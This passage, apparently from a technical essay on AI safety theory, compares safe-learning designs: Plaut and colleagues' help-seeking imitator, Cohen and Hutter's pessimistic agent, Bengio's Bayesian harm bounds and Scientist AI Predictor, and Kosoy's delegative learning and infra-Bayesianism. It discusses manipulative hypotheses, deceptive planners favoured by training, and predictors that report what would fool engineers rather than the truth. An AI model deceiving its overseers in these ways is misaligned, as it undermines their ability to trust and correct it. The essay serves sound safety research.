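| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that an initial set of recorded demonstrations could reduce it, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering queries.

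A Bayesian learner can avoid the dependence on $n$. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives weight to the possibility that any unprecedented event will bring the lowest possible reward from then on, and it hands control to a mentor when its expected reward falls too low. It spends on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ steps on exploratory periods under a mentor, however many numbers describe its situation. But its guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true environment, the requirement that Plaut and colleagues wanted to remove.

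### A dosing pump under both rules

A small example shows how this learner differs from the pessimistic imitator, which takes the lowest probability that any policy in its top set gives to each action. A pump gives patients a low or a high dose according to one number between 0 and 1. The mentor gives the low dose below 0.5 and the high dose from 0.5 upwards. A manipulative policy switches to the high dose at 0.499 and also gives the low dose between 0.700 and 0.701. It otherwise agrees with the mentor and has made no visible mistake so far. The help-seeking learner plans for a million steps, so its $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. It follows the manipulative policy's proposals and has a record of the mentor giving the high dose at 0.5002.

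| Patient | Imitator with the mentor's policy in its top set | Imitator that has lost the mentor's policy | Help-seeking learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7005 | Queries | Gives the low dose (wrong) | Queries, because the mentor never gave a low dose near there |
| 0.4995 | Queries | Gives the high dose (wrong) | Gives the high dose (wrong) |
| 0.3000, the first patient in that region | Gives the low dose | Gives the low dose | Queries |

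The help-seeking learner catches the error at 0.7005 regardless of the weight on the mentor's policy. Whenever the learner acts by itself, it repeats an action the mentor took in a nearby situation, so no policy in the class can cause a loss of more than $L\varepsilon$ in a single action. The learner therefore limits the effect of manipulative policies without excluding them. Realizability only limits how many such mistakes it makes. If the mentor's policy were missing from the class, each action would be as safe as before, but the small risks could add up over the run.

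At 0.4995, the harm depends on $L$. If the risk changes gradually with the patient's number, a dose that was right at 0.5002 does little harm at 0.4995. With $L=1{,}000$, however, $L\varepsilon$ is 1, so the bound allows a catastrophe with probability 1. Even with $L=1$, the formula gives roughly 1,000 mistakes for this class of policies, each with a risk of up to 0.001. Those risks add up to about 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing the total to 1% would take a run of several quadrillion steps (again ignoring constants).

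An obvious objection is that a small change in a situation can greatly increase the risk. Plaut and colleagues consider a spot on an X-ray that becomes much more dangerous above 3 mm, so that 3.0 and 3.1 mm are not similar in the relevant sense. They reply that a better description of the situation would place the two far apart. The learner doesn't need this description, only some way to measure the distance to the nearest recorded situation. They concede that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which is a major open problem. Plaut adds in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied such detection widely for tasks like image classification but much less for agents.

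The reply is fair as mathematics, but in practice the detector would probably be a trained network, and the proof doesn't prevent that network from being wrong in a manipulative way. The choice of description also determines which manipulators are possible. A policy here sees only the $n$ numbers, so it can't wait for a certain date unless the date is one of them. If the mentor's choices depend on the date or on past events, the description must include that information, and every added number makes the learner query more.

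Plaut and colleagues also criticize how Cohen and Hutter measure success. Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent eventually matches its mentor, but they compare the two from whatever history the agent has reached. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and another leads to 0 forever. If the agent takes the second where the mentor would have taken the first, it still counts as matching the mentor from then on, because the mentor couldn't do any better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor separately from the same starting point, so over $T$ steps this agent falls short by nearly $T$. Their main theorem keeps the shortfall small relative to $T$ if local generalization also holds for the way actions change the situation. The criticism applies to Cohen and Hutter's theorem about reward, but their separate theorem about unprecedented events covers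 the choice of the second action.

### The cost of tracking a class of policies

The learner avoids Bayesian inference about the world, but it still keeps a weight for every policy in its finite set. By a bound in the 2024 paper, the set needs at most $(41T)^d$ policies to approximate a class of VC dimension $d$ to within $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With $d=3$ and a million steps, that bound is about $7\times10^{22}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

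Part of their proof could make use of a cheaper learner. It takes any method that learns from seeing the right answer at every step, and shows it the answer only at randomly chosen queries. If the method's excess loss after $k$ answers is at most $R(k)$, its excess loss over $T$ steps with $k$ expected queries is at most

$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k).$$

Gated linear networks, which Cohen suggested as a safer building block because they have error bounds, are one candidate. Every neuron in such a network tries to predict the final answer. It receives probabilities $p_i$ from the layer below and combines them into

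$$p=\mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Bigr),$$

where the function $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a number back into a probability. A fixed gate looks at the original input and decides which set of weights $w_i$ the neuron uses. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.6 and weights of 1 and 0.5, the neuron predicts 0.83.

Each neuron learns from its own prediction error. For a fixed gate, this error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so a neuron can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Ordinary gradient descent has no such guarantee, and in the parity experiment it failed to find a far better network. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) proves that, under suitable conditions, these networks can represent any bounded function that meets a mild technical requirement. They are also guaranteed to find the solution if each neuron uses a no-regret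 method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights.

No-regret bounds hold for any sequence of data, including data influenced by the learner's own actions, so they avoid the objection that the usual bounds for neural networks assume new examples come from the same source as the training data. But they do not address manipulation. A typical no-regret bound allows a total excess loss of about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 nats over a million steps, and a single decisive error, in which the learner gives the true outcome a probability of one in a million, adds only 14. The network also has no rule for querying when a prediction is doubtful.

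Plaut and colleagues' method could supply such a rule, but they note that bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ are too weak for their final theorem. They get a stronger bound by assuming that some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor. A gated linear network would need a comparably strong bound to replace their large set of policies.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and other researchers took a different approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Another system proposes an action, and a Bayesian learner limits the probability that the action does harm. The learner considers a set of theories, and the true one, $i^*$, must have positive prior weight. By the same argument that keeps the mentor's policy in the imitator's top set, the posterior weight of $i^*$ stays above $\delta$ times its prior weight for ever, with probability at least $1-\delta$.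 As long as it does,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*) \le \max_i \frac{P(i\mid \text{data})\,P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

The right-hand side is a maximum over a set of theories that includes the true theory, whose term is at least as large as the left-hand side.

A second bound uses a top set with a threshold $\alpha$ below $\delta P(i^*)$. The true theory then stays in the set with the same probability, and while it does, the real risk is at most the highest risk that any theory in the set predicts. To compare the two bounds, suppose the true theory had a prior weight of 1%, $\delta$ is 5%, and the evidence has left two theories. Theory A gives a proposed action a 0.0001 probability of harm, and theory B gives it 0.3.

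| Posterior weight of theory B | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No information (above 1) | 0.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

A manipulative theory can raise either bound by predicting harm that wouldn't occur, and so block a useful action, but it can't hide harm that the true theory predicts. The method therefore bounds the effect of manipulative theories in one direction, as the pessimistic imitator does. Like the imitator, it requires a realizable truth, exact posterior weights and a guess at $P(i^*)$, and it has to calculate the risk under every theory that matters. The method changes what the proof protects, but its assumptions are no easier for a limited learner to satisfy.

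### What the Scientist AI theorem requires of training

The Scientist AI programme addresses that problem by training a network, the Predictor, to approximate the posterior. Its 2026 safety theorem measures danger by the exact posterior's predictions, so it doesn't require realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues instead require that the exact posterior would be safe when used with the guard that withholds risky answers, and that nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the outcome.

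At any point in training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C\,R.$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band of untrained networks with similar training loss, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If $R$ is $10^{-12}$ and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

The theorem therefore doesn't require the training error to be below any particular level. A useful Predictor needs a low error, but the safety bound also applies to a badly trained one. The theorem does require dangerous networks to be rare at every level of error, including the lowest, which is a much stronger condition than being rare overall. Suppose one random network in $10^{30}$ predicts well, and one in $10^{32}$ predicts well and is dangerous. Such dangerous networks are extraordinarily rare overall, but they make up 1% of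 the good predictors, so $R$ is at least 1%.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because a dangerous network's errors would have to be coordinated, and $C$ to be small because training never rewards predictions for their consequences. They apply this rule so strictly that developers may not even choose between saved versions of the network by comparing the errors those versions make after release. New observations can go only into the data for a later training run, and the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next.

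These rules remove a direct reason for training to favour dangerous networks, but they don't rule out an indirect one. If dangerous networks happened to be simpler than safe ones with the same loss, and training favoured simple networks, $C$ could be very large. This is Hubinger's argument about deceptive planners in other terms. Bengio and colleagues accept that such accidental correlations are possible, and the theorem assumes they stay limited. Nobody has measured $C$ or $R$ for a real network.

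The theorem thus limits the probability that training produces a manipulative Predictor. This limit does not cover manipulative hypotheses within the posterior, since a Predictor that copied a manipulated posterior perfectly would have zero error. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the exact posterior is safe. Anyone who accepts Christiano's argument about the universal prior would want a reason to believe that assumption for the prior in question.

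### Whether the Predictor reports the truth

Another difficulty is that good training labels may not determine what a predictor learns to report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

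The paper's argument concerns trained agents in general, and Bengio and colleagues address the same problem in their own design. Their data separate claims from facts, so "the engineer called this code correct" and "this code is correct" are different statements. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the data, and it must propose the second statement whenever the first one occurs. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each. A false answer about safety would need a chain of explanations consistent with all the other probabilities the Predictor assigns, and people could inspect that chain.

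Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to prevail because a single fact can account for what many people say about it. This reasoning is convincing when the people could have noticed a mistake independently. But if the code would fool all of them, "it looks correct to engineers" explains their statements just as well as "it is correct". Bengio and colleagues call their expectation a premise that researchers have to test. They also concede that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words, and that their design only partly solves the problem. Finally, they reply that a hidden planner would still have to make coordinated errors about harm, so the argument again depends on the size of $R$ and $C$.

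### Learning from a mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps Bayesian inference but assumes that the true environment belongs to a manageable set of finitely many environments, each with finitely many states. Some contain traps that the agent can never escape. Even with a finite set, no agent can be sure of learning to act well by itself, because two environments may look identical until the agent takes an action that is best in one and fatal in the other.

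The agent can instead let a mentor act. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and takes the best action with probability at least $p$. The agent can then learn from the mentor's choices which actions are safe, and from the rewards which of those is best. With $p=1\%$, 459 queries in a given state are enough for a 99% chance of seeing the best action there. In the long run the agent earns close to the best possible reward, so it can surpass the mentor, which an imitator isn't meant to do.

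Plaut and colleagues point out that the reward the agent may lose grows in proportion to the number of states. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the agent's situation, there are about $10^{30}$ possible states, and the agent will rarely see the same one twice. Calculating the posterior is feasible because the list of hypotheses is finite, but the list must include the true hypothesis.

Cohen raised another objection in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He asked whether there was any limit on the agent's chance of falling into a trap if the mentor had a one-in-a-billion chance of falling into it. Kosoy confirmed that the published theorem sets no limit in that case, because it assumes the mentor's chance is exactly zero. She said the proof extends easily to a mentor who occasionally takes unsafe actions, as long as the mentor takes them much less often than the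 best action. A related version of her agent already allows for such a mentor.

Cohen still saw a difference, because Kosoy's designers have to know something about how often the mentor takes unsafe actions, while his only have to guess the prior weight of the truth. Kosoy answered that her agent needs stronger assumptions because it tries to do better than its mentor. Designers who don't know the mentor's error rates can still choose settings that make the agent's losses vanish in the limit, but they lose the numerical bound.

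Both methods treat manipulative hypotheses in much the same way. The agent queries when the hypotheses it still considers plausible differ on what is safe, so a false hypothesis can't lead it into a trap while the true one remains plausible. This bounds the effect of manipulative hypotheses, but only if the true world is on the finite list.

### Hypotheses that leave parts of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy's attempt to remove that last condition. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, in the simplest case, a whole set $H$ of probability distributions. The agent plans for the worst distribution in the set:

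$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in H}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $U$ is what the agent wants to maximize. The true world no longer has to equal one of the agent's hypotheses, and only has to lie within one of these sets.

Suppose an agent sees a sequence in which every third bit is 1 exactly when the two bits before it differ, and something too complicated for the agent to model chooses the other bits. The agent may be unable to compute any ordinary hypothesis that describes this sequence correctly. But the set of all distributions that obey the rule for every third bit is easy to describe, and it contains the true one. If the agent wins 1 for a correct bet, loses 1 for a wrong one and can decline to bet, it will bet on every third bit and decline the rest. Over 300 bits it is sure to win 100, even if an opponent chooses the other 200 bits to defeat it.

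This would help when a limited class leaves out the truth, and when an environment does the opposite of whatever a computable predictor expects. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy also expects to need it when an imitator learns from a team of earlier AI systems, because such a team soon becomes too complicated to simulate exactly.

It is less clear whether this would control manipulative hypotheses. In the example, a manipulative hypothesis might predict all 300 bits correctly and then deviate, while the honest one makes no prediction for two thirds of them. An agent that values precise predictions could favor the manipulative hypothesis, and one that always assumes the worst may do very little. Kosoy's comments include no theorem that settles this. A learner that queries whenever its hypotheses do not determine the right action would be cautious enough,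 but the number of queries would depend on how much of the world the honest hypothesis covers.

Christiano thought an acceptable bound on queries would probably need a way to avoid assuming realizability, but he was fairly uncertain that infra-Bayesianism would provide one. He also doubted that the prior people write down would match their real beliefs closely enough. Kosoy replied that the match only has to be good enough, just as two reasonable universal machines lead to similar universal priors. She did not claim to know the right prior over infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and thought specifying it fully would be most of the work of building a general AI.
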